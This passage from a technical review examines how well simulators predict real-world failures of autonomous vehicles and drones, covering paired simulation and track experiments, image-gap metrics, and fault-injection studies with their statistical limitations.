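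Another option is to treat a common condition as if it were rare. A developer could replace all the real night images in the training set with simulated ones, then test the detector on thousands of real night images. This would measure how well simulated night images substitute for real ones. To apply the result to a rarer condition, such as volcanic ash on the road, the developer would have to assume that the simulator reproduces ash as well as it reproduces darkness, and would have hardly any real images to test that assumption.

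## Experiments that repeat the same tests in simulation and reality

Developers also use simulators to test trained systems. This only works if the simulated result matches what the real machine would do in the same situation, and the most direct check is to run the same test in simulation and reality. A mismatch can be a false pass, in which the system passes only in simulation, or a false failure, in which it fails only in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that false passes create unjustified confidence, while false failures lead engineers to look for defects that exist only in the simulator.

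### A pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated one scenario with a full-size car. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates partway and then walks on. The car ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, which uses neural networks to detect obstacles in lidar data. The team scanned a test site in California and built a detailed copy of it in a driving simulator.

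Three numbers defined each test case: how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A program drew 1,294 combinations at random and simulated them all. About 2% of the cases were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The team then plotted the results and picked seven cases to run on the track. They left out a group of unsafe cases with long waiting times because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

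On the track, a motorized platform pulled a dummy across the road. The team made 23 runs:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and unlike any unsafe case | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the eight runs that should have been unsafe, five were (62.5%), and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 that should have been safe, 14 were (93.3%). These percentages are very uncertain, with exact 95% confidence intervals of about 24% to 91% for the unsafe runs and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent when many repeat the same case.

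The one false pass matters more than the three false failures, even though the 62.5% looks like the weaker result. If a simulated failure doesn't recur on the track, the engineer has lost 10 to 15 minutes on the run. Engineers have much less reason to repeat a test that the car passed in simulation, so a false pass may not be discovered until the car is on a public road.

In simulation, 1,268 of the 1,294 cases were passes and 26 were failures. If the track percentages applied to all of them, about 16 of the failures and 85 of the passes would be unsafe in reality, so the simulator would have found only 16 of 101 dangerous cases. The true share is probably higher, because the team deliberately tested passes that were similar to failures. But 15 runs are compatible with a false-pass rate anywhere between 0.2% and 32%.

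In the false pass, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulated distance was larger than in one of the two cases the team had chosen as clearly safe, so a large margin in simulation did not guarantee safety on the track.

Some of the mismatch arose because a person on the track started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the timings recorded in those runs. They measured the worst deviation between paths, counting a metre and a second equally. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4.

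The experiment provides even less evidence about learned perception. After replaying the logs of the six unsafe runs, the team attributed only the collision to perception, because the software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. They attributed four runs in which the car alternated between yielding and overtaking to planning, and the remaining run to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

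### A small car and its simulated copy

Researchers can run many more tests with small vehicles. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre track, along with a simulated copy of both. Three types of neural network steered the car from camera images, and each could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. The team altered the images during the drive with 19 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths. They ran one lap in simulation and one on the real track for each of the 285 combinations of network, corruption and strength.

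The outcome was equally severe in simulation and on the real car in 165 settings (58%), worse on the real car in 76 (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%). The networks passed 86 settings in simulation but failed 25 of these on the real car, a false-pass rate of 29%. In 21 of the 25 failures, the car left the track and could not return. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation caused some of the largest discrepancies, with 18 passes out of 45 in simulation and only 7 on the real car. When the corruption reduced image resolution, the real car did slightly better than the simulated one, with 35 passes against 30.

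The team also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. Simulation overstated their effect. The outcome was worse in simulation than on the real car in 16 of 36 settings and better in none, possibly because clean simulated images are easier to attack than noisy real ones. The direction of the error therefore depends on the disturbance, so a developer can't correct simulated results with a single safety margin.

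The simulator's errors may not explain all of these mismatches. Stocco and colleagues trained one set of networks on simulated images for the simulated car and another on real images for the real car, so some mismatches may come from differences in training. Others may be due to chance, because they ran only one lap per setting.

The team also found that the distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality, even though the cars followed different paths. Comparing only the networks' outputs would therefore have made the simulator seem accurate. The networks' uncertainty was more informative. The team estimated it by repeatedly switching off random parts of a network and measuring how much its steering changed. Repeating only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty on the real car would have found 21 of the 25 false passes with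 about half the tests.

### Replacing the simulator piece by piece

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a similar small car to find out which part of the simulation causes the mismatches. They compared real driving with three other set-ups:

| Set-up | Car's motion | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | Simulated | Simulated |
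| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated obstacles added |
| Real driving | Real | Real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, cameras around the room tracked the real car, and the simulator generated what its sensors would detect from each position.

The team tested two driving systems. One was a neural network trained on real camera images, and the other was a conventional program that found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points. Both passed an easy test in every set-up. In the harder tests, they failed this often:

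| Test and system | SIL | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend, camera network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend, lidar program | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera network | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, lidar program | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

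On the bend, SIL produced false failures for the camera network and false passes for the lidar program. It also produced false passes for the camera network in the unfamiliar room.

Using a real car removed almost all of the actuation gap, the difference in how the car responds to commands. On sharp turns, the simulated car's path was 38 cm from the real one. The vehicle-in-the-loop path was 1 cm from it, as expected, because the same physical car was driving. But using the real car did little to bring the system's behaviour closer to its behaviour in reality. On the bend, the camera network's path was 3.25 metres from its real path in SIL and 3.55 metres with the real car and simulated images. With mixed-reality images, the distance fell to 0.30 metres.

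The sensing gap was therefore the main problem. Another experiment supports this for the lidar program. When the team gave its planner the true obstacle positions, all eight real and all eight simulated runs succeeded, and the distance between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

The experiments had few runs. If the lidar program's true failure rate were the same in SIL and in reality, a split as uneven as 0 failures in 8 runs and 4 failures in 8 would still occur about 8% of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's graphics are not fully photorealistic, which may have enlarged the sensing gap.

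A more basic limitation of mixed reality is that the real camera can capture rare conditions only when they occur. Mixed reality reproduced the failures in the unfamiliar room because the camera was in that room. To test the car in fog, a developer would have to wait for fog or add it to the images with software, and artificial fog would bring back part of the sensing gap.

The experiment also left out errors that can arise when developers move the driving software to a car's own computer, because the team ran it on the same workstation in every set-up to keep delays equal. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, warn that a network can behave differently after developers compress and convert it for the car's computer.

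The actuation gap matters more in extreme manoeuvres. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real stunt driving, including J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The simulator's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, but its peak roll was about a tenth of the real one. Higher speed explains part of the difference in acceleration. The simulated car reached 12.8 metres per second and the real one 5.6, which on the same curve would make the acceleration about five times as high. But a real car would also roll more at the higher speed, so the simulator's model of the car must be wrong, which nobody would have noticed from the simulated or real data alone.

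### Two simulators and one test

If simulators were accurate, they would also agree with each other. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) checked this by testing a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with one pedestrian crossing a straight road and no buildings or shadows.

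A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, speed and direction to find 400 collisions or near misses in each simulator. The team called a case unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each simulator's cases in the other:

| Cases found in | Result there | Number | Same result in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Unsafe | 229 | 78 (34%) |
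| PreScan | Safe | 171 | 133 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Unsafe | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Safe | 164 | 164 (100%) |

PreScan and Pro-SiVIC gave different results on 189 of the 400 PreScan cases, so at least one simulator must have been wrong each time. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, which had nothing to do with detection. In the other 45, the system detected a pedestrian that it had missed in PreScan.

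Engineers would also have drawn different conclusions about what caused the failures. The PreScan results pointed mainly to speeds above 68 km/h, while the Pro-SiVIC results pointed to the pedestrian's direction and walking speed. The only consistent finding was that the system failed above about 72 km/h.

Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this with an experiment in which two simulators together predicted the failures of a lane-keeping network better than either did alone. However, the predictions were checked against a third simulation, a digital copy of the vehicle, so the result doesn't show that the pair predicts real failures. The method prioritizes failures on which both simulators agree. This should reduce false failures, but a developer more worried about false passes should follow up any case that fails in either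 simulator. If both simulators omit the same effect, neither approach will reveal it.

The same question arises when developers combine a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. *SimFusion* (2026) divides tests between two such simulators and treats systematic agreement between them as a prerequisite.

### Measures of the gap between images

Because test drives are expensive, researchers also compare real and simulated images of the same scene. The simplest measure is the average squared difference between the values $r_j$ and $s_j$ of corresponding pixels:

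$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j - s_j)^2$$

This measure can be misleading for perception. Shifting a detailed image by one pixel can change the score a lot without affecting a detector. But leaving out a distant pedestrian would hardly change the score, because the pedestrian may occupy only 1,000 of the image's two million pixels.

Feature distances instead compare the two images in a network's feature space, using $\lVert \phi(r) - \phi(s) \rVert$. For whole datasets, a common version is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features:

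$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ, using features from a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. Those features may not reflect what matters for driving. Hagn found that training on a dataset with a lower FID to the real images could produce a worse network than training on a dataset with a higher FID.

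Hagn therefore based a different metric on performance. One network trains on synthetic images and another on real ones, and both assign a class to every pixel of the same $N$ real test images. Each network gets a score per image, and the metric is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of scores. If $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the version that Hagn names, the Wasserstein-2 distance, is

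$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\right)^2}$$

Suppose one network scores 0.5 on each of four images, and another scores 0.2 on one and 0.6 on the other three. Both average 0.5, but the distance between them is about 0.17 because the metric reflects the second network's low score on one image.

Hagn trained six copies of a network on the same real images, from different random starting points, to check that the metric reflects the training data and not chance. Their score distributions were nearly identical, which suggests that chance has little effect. All six copies had the same design, however, so the test doesn't rule out an effect from network design. The metric also needs labelled real images. Because it sorts the scores, it doesn't account for which images each network fails on, so a network that fails only at night could have a distance of zero from one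 that fails only by day.

For testing, the most relevant measure is whether a detector makes the same errors on both images of a pair:

$$R = \frac{\text{objects missed in both images}}{\text{objects missed in the real image}}$$

Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real images and 50 in the simulated ones, but only five pedestrians are missed in both. The miss rates match and the detector's results agree for 91% of the pedestrians, but $R$ is only 10%. The simulator would be adequate for estimating the overall miss rate but almost useless for identifying which pedestrians the detector would miss in reality.

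### One detector on real and simulated scenes

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, compared detection results frame by frame at the Dutch research organization TNO. They ran two vehicle detectors on five KITTI drives and on Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of the same drives. These are the results for the larger detector:

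| Scene | Average precision, real / simulated | False detections, real / simulated | Missed vehicles, real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 0.75 / 0.63 | 3,028 / 913 | 345 / 1,681 |
| City road and intersection | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1,099 / 524 | 403 / 473 |
| Waiting at an intersection | 0.63 / 0.66 | 571 / 211 | 163 / 147 |
| Forest road | 0.86 / 0.88 | 1,022 / 267 | 114 / 89 |
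| Highway | 0.65 / 0.60 | 4,551 / 1,915 | 1,350 / 2,774 |

On the city road with an intersection, the average scores were equal, but the detector made about twice as many false detections in the real images as in the simulated ones. Part of this difference came from the labels. Human annotators had left out many partly hidden cars, so correct detections of them counted as false. The simulator labelled even cars that were almost invisible, and each of these counted as a miss. On the forest road, the virtual copy also lacked some of the real cars.

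The team also compared two statistical tests. An unpaired test, which compares only the averages, found significant differences in two of the five scenes, while a paired test, which uses the difference in score between each pair of matching frames, found significant differences in four. The paired test is better at detecting small but consistent differences. Both tests probably overstate the significance because consecutive video frames are very similar.

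For a second experiment, the team filmed an intersection in Eindhoven and built its own simulation of it in four conditions. It did not copy individual frames but placed vehicles at random. The larger detector's average precision was:

| | Dry day | Rainy day | Dry night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Simulated | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Darkness caused the whole drop in score in simulation, and rain had no harmful effect. In the real images, rain at night did most of the damage, while darkness alone made little difference. A developer who tested only a dry day and a rainy night would have missed this discrepancy, because the total drops were fairly close, at 0.14 in simulation and 0.18 in reality. The real score for each condition comes from only 60 labelled frames of a single video, so the results may not hold for other nights.

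Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to check a simulator without labelled real images. They compared how the detectors' confidence varied with a vehicle's position in real and simulated images, but the patterns differed significantly in most cases. They conclude that nobody has yet found a method that works without real data for comparison.

### Few scenarios, mild conditions and hardly any faults

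Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions. Only 55 used a reference in which the scene, sensing and vehicle control were all real, a category that can include recordings. Only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes, so it is hard to tell which inaccuracies change a test result.

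Much of the difficulty comes from the number of real tests required. By the rule of three, an engineer must repeat about 300 simulated passes in reality, without a failure, to show that the false-pass rate is below 1%. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people and half a day to set up their scenario, and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs would take six days for one pedestrian at one intersection, and a software update could make some of the results obsolete.

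Researchers can start from real failures and check whether a simulator reproduces them. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a world model whose developers did this with failures from recorded drives. The new version did better than the old one in some cases, about as well in most, and worse in others. This method directly tests whether a simulator can produce failures that matter, but it covers only failures that have already happened.

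The test conditions were also mild. Fremont and colleagues tested on streets with a speed limit below 30 miles per hour, both small-car experiments took place on short, simple tracks without moving traffic, and the TNO recordings contain no rainstorms or heavy fog. More demanding conditions are hard to test safely. The stunt-driving researchers sensibly used their simulator to choose the real tests with the lowest risk, but as a result they checked the simulator least in situations where a real failure would be most dangerous.

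None of these paired experiments disabled a sensor or damaged a motor. The closest were the small-car tests by Stocco and colleagues, in which software added noise and blur to the real car's camera images, much like an emulated camera fault. Those tests produced many false passes, but most of the corruptions imitated weather, lighting or image compression, and the networks' task was to steer the car, not to detect camera faults.

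## Fault-injection studies without a real vehicle

In much of the research on faults, engineers inject them into a simulation. They corrupt a sensor signal, a program variable or a bit in a processor while a simulated vehicle drives or flies, and record the response. Detectors trained on these recordings have reached near-perfect scores. But the engineers choose every fault, so the results depend on which faults they choose and how closely those resemble the faults that arise in service.

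### How engineers specify a fault

On the hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig of Abboush and colleagues, which simulates a car with a petrol engine, the engineer sets three attributes for each fault: its type, its location and its time. Other tools add more. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes a fault as

$$F = (\tau, a, d, s, h)$$

where $\tau$ is the type, $a$ the condition that activates the fault, $d$ its duration, $s$ its severity and $h$ the hazard that the engineers expect. For example, the accelerator-pedal sensor might read 10% too high for five seconds whenever the car enters a bend, which could make it leave its lane.

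Faults can be injected almost anywhere. *Intelligent Fault Detection and Classification Based on Hybrid Deep Learning Methods* lists sensors, actuators, control units, the network, the power supply and the functional specification as possible locations, but its experiments inject faults only into sensor and communication signals.

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis*, Abboush, Bamal and colleagues (2022) used nine types of signal fault, which could be transient or permanent. The table gives their usual mathematical forms, where $x(t)$ is the true signal, $y(t)$ is what the controller receives, and the fault starts at time $t_0$.

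| Type | Received signal | What sets the severity |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | $y(t) = x(t) + b$ | The size of $b$ |
| Gain | $y(t) = a\,x(t)$ | How far $a$ is from 1 |
| Stuck value | $y(t) = c$ | How far $c$ is from the true signal |
| Hard-over | $y(t) = x_{max}$ or $x_{min}$ | The sensor's range |
| Drift | $y(t) = x(t) + k(t - t_0)$ | The rate $k$ |
| Noise | $y(t) = x(t) + \varepsilon(t)$, with $\varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | The spread $\sigma$ |
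| Spike | $y(t) = x(t) + A$ at isolated moments | The height $A$ and the number of spikes |
| Delay | $y(t) = x(t - \Delta)$ | The delay $\Delta$ |
| Packet loss | $y(t) = x(t_{last})$, the last value that arrived | The share of packets lost |

Different faults can produce identical data. If an engine runs at a steady 2,000 revolutions per minute and the sensor reports 2,100, the fault could be an offset of 100, a gain of 1.05 or a value stuck at 2,100. A delay would not change a steady reading. These faults can be told apart only when the engine speed changes, so a recording is useful for training only if the vehicle does something that reveals the fault. Abboush (2024) notes in *Machine Learning-based Intelligent Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Real-Time Validation Process* that bumps in the road and unsafe driving can also cause anomalies in the signals of a healthy car.

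### The number of possible faults

Abboush and colleagues built their dataset of fault recordings by injecting faults into two signals, accelerator-pedal position and engine speed, during two drives, one on a highway and one on a standard test cycle. Injecting each of the nine fault types singly into each signal on each drive would take 36 recordings, and they made 18. Pairing any type in one signal with any type in the other gives 81 combinations, or 162 recordings over the two drives. They made 30, covering 15 combinations. The dataset therefore contains about a quarter of the 198 possible recordings, even counting only one severity and one starting time for each fault.

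With $L$ signals, $K$ types, $S$ severities, $T$ starting times and $D$ drives, the numbers of single faults and of pairs that start together are

$$N_1 = L K S T D, \qquad N_2 = \binom{L}{2} (KS)^2\, T D$$

The team names about 15 signals that its rig can alter, including battery voltage, coolant temperature and the throttle. With four severities and ten starting times, there would be 10,800 single faults and 2,721,600 pairs of faults. HIL simulation runs in real time, so if each drive lasted five minutes, one rig would take about 26 years to record all the pairs.

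The sensors that observe a vehicle's surroundings also have many possible faults to test. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) published 94 fault routines for cameras, lidars and radars in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Each routine has four severities, which makes 376 single faults and 69,936 possible pairs of faults from different routines. These counts don't include variations in scene or starting time.

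The effect of a fault depends on what the vehicle is doing, so engineers need to inject it at more than one starting time. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), the controller tolerated a delayed accelerator-pedal signal during the first 120 seconds of a drive, but between 175 and 375 seconds the same fault changed the engine speed so much that the car violated its safety requirements.

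When Abboush and colleagues combined a stuck pedal signal with a delayed engine-speed signal, the car could not accelerate and slowed to 18 km/h. They describe the resulting signal pattern as new, so a detector trained only on recordings of the separate faults may not detect the combination.

### Guided search for dangerous faults

Since nobody can simulate every fault, engineers can try to predict which ones are dangerous. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool called DriveFI for this purpose. It uses a safety margin

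$$\delta = d_{safe} - d_{stop}$$

where $d_{safe}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything or leaving its lane, and $d_{stop}$ is the distance it needs to stop under the hardest comfortable braking. A fault $f$ is safety-critical if the margin is positive without it and predicted to be zero or negative with it:

$$F_{crit} = \{f : \delta > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \hat{\delta}_{do(f)} \le 0\}$$

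The notation $do(f)$ means that the engineer forces a variable to the faulty value. In one example, another car cut in and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the margin became negative, and the cars collided.

The predictions come from a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability distribution of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. Jha and colleagues arranged the variables in the same order as the driving software, from detected objects through planned commands to throttle, brake and steering, and linked three successive moments. They fitted the model to simulated drives with and without random faults. The search then has four steps:

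1. Simulate a drive without faults and record the variables in every scene, meaning every camera frame.
2. For each scene and fault type, set one variable to its faulty value and use the network to predict the car's next speed and direction.
3. Calculate the new stopping distance from the equations of motion, and keep the fault if the margin is no longer positive.
4. Inject each of these faults in a full simulation.

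The team applied this to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in three city scenarios with 2,400 scenes each. With 41 fault types, there were 295,200 possible faults. The network selected 561 as safety-critical in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) led to a hazard, in which the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. All 460 occurred in 68 scenes, such as the moment when the software first registered a pedestrian. Without a vehicle or pedestrian in the car's path, the search found no critical faults.

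By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. This is good evidence that guided search is more efficient, but the two searches did not sample the same faults. If 460 of the 295,200 faults were hazardous, 5,000 drawn at random from that list should have included about eight hazardous ones. Of the random injections, 2,400 flipped bits in a graphics processor while different driving software, made by NVIDIA, drove on highways. Only 1.9% of those flips changed a driving command without crashing the software, and the car recovered every time.

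The published speed-up of 3,690 times is also too high. It compares the four-hour search with the 615 days needed to simulate every fault in one scenario. Including all three scenarios and the 54 hours of checking reduces the speed-up to about 760 times, not counting the simulations used to fit the network. Simulating all the faults that the network rejected would have taken about five years, so nobody knows how many hazardous faults it missed. The equations of motion also left out skidding, weather and slopes.

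### Faults in complete driving systems

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler tool that measures how faults affect driving as a whole. The tool can alter sensor readings (data faults), flip or freeze bits (hardware faults), delay, drop or reorder messages (timing faults), and add noise to a neural network's parameters (machine-learning faults). It reports how many trips the car completes, its traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between a fault and the first violation, which is how long a detector has to react.

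In AVFI's early tests in the CARLA simulator, a neural network drove using one front camera. Traffic violations increased considerably as the injected delay between the network's decision and the car's response rose to two seconds. This is expected, since a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. AVFI also counts fog and broken road signs as possible sources of data faults, although they are triggering conditions, so a result for "data faults" may not involve a broken sensor.

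In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) trained a language model to write fault tests. The model takes an ordinary CARLA scenario and a fault's type, activation condition and severity, and produces a modified scenario. They trained it on 600 scenario-fault combinations and tested it on 200 others. For driving software with separate perception, planning and control modules, about 89% of the generated programs compiled and ran, compared with 55% before training.

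Two researchers compared their results with ADDT, an earlier hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) study in which they had both taken part. In ADDT, real embedded computers ran the driving software while CARLA simulated the car and its surroundings. The table shows the share of successful trips when the camera lost 1% or 10% of its frames.

| Manoeuvre | 1% lost, ADDT | 1% lost, FaultGene | 10% lost, ADDT | 10% lost, FaultGene |
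|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 100.0% | 99.6% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 94.8% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

Yuan and Kurdahi wanted to reproduce the relative risks, not the exact success rates, and they did. Overtaking was the most sensitive manoeuvre in both studies. But with 10% of frames lost, 45% of overtaking attempts failed in ADDT and only 38% in FaultGene, so the generated tests understated the failure rate where it was highest. Some of the agreement was also to be expected, because the team had used hand-prepared ADDT runs to correct the model's training examples. Any error in how CARLA simulates a car would affect both studies, so comparing them could not reveal it.

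### Detectors trained and tested on simulated faults

Other studies use injected faults to train detectors. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026) studied broken propeller blades on a six-rotor vertical-take-off drone. They simulated 200 versions of one short flight, with random damage of up to 10% of the blade radius. They trained a network on 464,160 samples to estimate the damage to each rotor. On 116,040 test samples, most of its errors were below about one percentage point.

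The dataset is less varied than its number of samples suggests. Each sample is a one-second window of 100 time steps, and a new window begins at every step, so neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 steps. One 30-second flight yields 2,901 windows, all with the same damage. The dataset contains only 200 patterns of damage, whereas six rotors with three possible damage levels each would allow 729 combinations.

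The overlap could also cause leakage between the training and test sets. The paper does not specify how the team split the windows, but a random split would leave about 96% of the test windows with an immediate neighbour in the training set. For its real flights, the team trained a new network from scratch, so it never tested the simulation-trained network on real data.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, simulated the faults themselves in more detail. They built a digital twin (a simulated copy) of a Cessna 172 light aircraft and modelled 19 engine faults through their physical effects. For example, a faulty oil cooler raises the oil temperature, which thins the oil and lowers its pressure. Several readings therefore change together, as they would in a real engine.

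The team simulated 80 flights for each fault and 80 healthy ones, using 1,120 for training and 480 for testing. It also simulated each flight again without the fault but with the same starting conditions and the same random sensor noise. If $s$ is the healthy signal, $f$ the effect of the fault and $n$ the noise, subtracting the second flight from the first gives

$$r = (s + f + n) - (s + n) = f$$

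This holds only until the autopilot's reaction to the fault makes the two flights diverge, so the team used only the first 120 seconds after each fault began. With these differences as input, alongside the raw readings, the detector reached an average F1 score of about 96%. But a real aircraft has no fault-free copy with identical noise. Comparing it with a simulation would give

$$r_{real} = f + (s_{real} - s_{sim}) + (n_{real} - n_{sim})$$

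and the last two terms could hide a weak fault. Wei and colleagues also tested a version that could run on an aircraft, in which a second network predicts the healthy readings. It scored 95.5%, compared with 91.4% for a detector that used only the raw readings. This is the more relevant result, but the second network also learned what "healthy" means from the simulator. The team left calibration with real flight data for future work.

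The detector was 96.2% accurate on 480 flights, so it made about 18 mistakes. Most involved either healthy flights or a mild fault called "engine requires maintenance". Those two classes had only 48 test flights between them, so the detector may have misjudged more than a third of them. Errors on healthy flights would matter more in service, where almost every flight is healthy. If a detector raised a false alarm on 5% of healthy flights and one flight in 1,000 had a fault, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real fault.

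A high score in simulation shows that the modelled faults leave distinguishable traces in the chosen signals and that a network can learn them, which is useful to know before damaging a real aircraft for tests. A detector that can't recognize a fault in clean simulated data will probably also struggle to recognize it in a real engine, unless the real fault has symptoms that the simulator omits, such as vibration.

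However, the score does not measure the detection rate for real faults or the false-alarm rate in service. Sarker and colleagues cite another team's propeller-fault detector that scored above 99% in simulation but 76.3% in real indoor flights. The Cessna detector must also assign every recording to one of its 20 classes, so it would mislabel any other fault.

### Injected faults and field faults

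Engineers often choose faults for reasons other than how common the faults are in service. According to *A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems*, they usually choose fault types to suit the system under test and the aim of the test. Possenti and colleagues use routines that reproduce symptoms, and state that their experiments did not focus on characterizing particular hardware breakdowns. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) write that earlier work on driving software concentrated on causing system failures "instead of making the faults realistic".

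Wan and colleagues used both real and injected faults, which allows a small comparison. Their tool finds out which component caused a simulated collision or other violation. It replaces a component's output with the correct values from the simulator and checks whether the violation disappears. (No such correct values exist for planning, so the tool blames planning if the violation persists when every other component is perfect.)

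The team searched 9,711 accepted code changes for bugs it could reproduce and found six, then added two from an earlier study. Seven of the eight bugs were in planning and one was in perception. Only about a quarter of the faults the team injected were in planning, and the rest were spread over perception, prediction, control and localization.

Eight bugs are too few to show where most real bugs occur, and the team could include only those it managed to reproduce. But a larger share of these bugs than of the injected faults were in planning, where faults are much quicker to identify. As a result, the tool took an average of 4.7 minutes on the real bugs and about 15 minutes on the injected faults, if each component counts equally. An evaluation on injected faults alone would have overstated how long the tool takes on these real bugs.

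The nine signal faults also differed in kind from the real planning bugs. The 2022 paper by Abboush and colleagues distinguishes random hardware faults, such as lost data, from systematic faults, which come from the design. The signal faults represent the random kind. One of the real planning bugs was a fixed setting for the space the car leaves beside obstacles, which made it stop for two objects entirely outside its lane. Adding an offset or noise to a sensor signal would not recreate that bug.

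Wan and colleagues describe a crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software predicted her path wrongly. Bit flips in the DriveFI experiments also caused wrong classifications, but these lasted at most eight frames, or about a second, and never altered a driving command. An engineer could inject a longer series of changing classifications, but would have to know that this might happen and that each change would erase the record of the pedestrian's movement.

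An injected fault can have a realistic effect even if its cause differs from that of the real failure. DriveFI can recreate a type of situation resembling a fatal Tesla crash, in which the car ahead changed lanes and revealed another vehicle. Jha and colleagues attribute the real crash to a design problem that delayed recognition of that vehicle. A temporary computer fault could cause the same delay, so simulating one can help engineers test whether the rest of the system would prevent a crash.

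### Severe faults instead of realistic ones

Engineers who test fault tolerance can reply that severity matters more than realism. If a car remains safe when its throttle command jumps to the maximum, it will probably remain safe when the command is 5% too high. The engineers don't need to know what caused the error or how often it occurs. On this view, the extreme values that DriveFI injects are an advantage.

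This works only if a more severe fault always does at least as much harm, which is not true of many systems. Software can reject an impossible reading but accept a plausible wrong one. A slow drift can likewise escape a check that would catch a sudden jump. Jha and colleagues only doubled or halved quantities such as speed and position, because the driving software might have recognized larger errors. The duration of a fault also matters. In their experiments without guided search, a single wrong value caused no hazards, but full throttle for 30 consecutive frames did. Engineers therefore need to test plausible and long-lasting errors as well as the largest ones.

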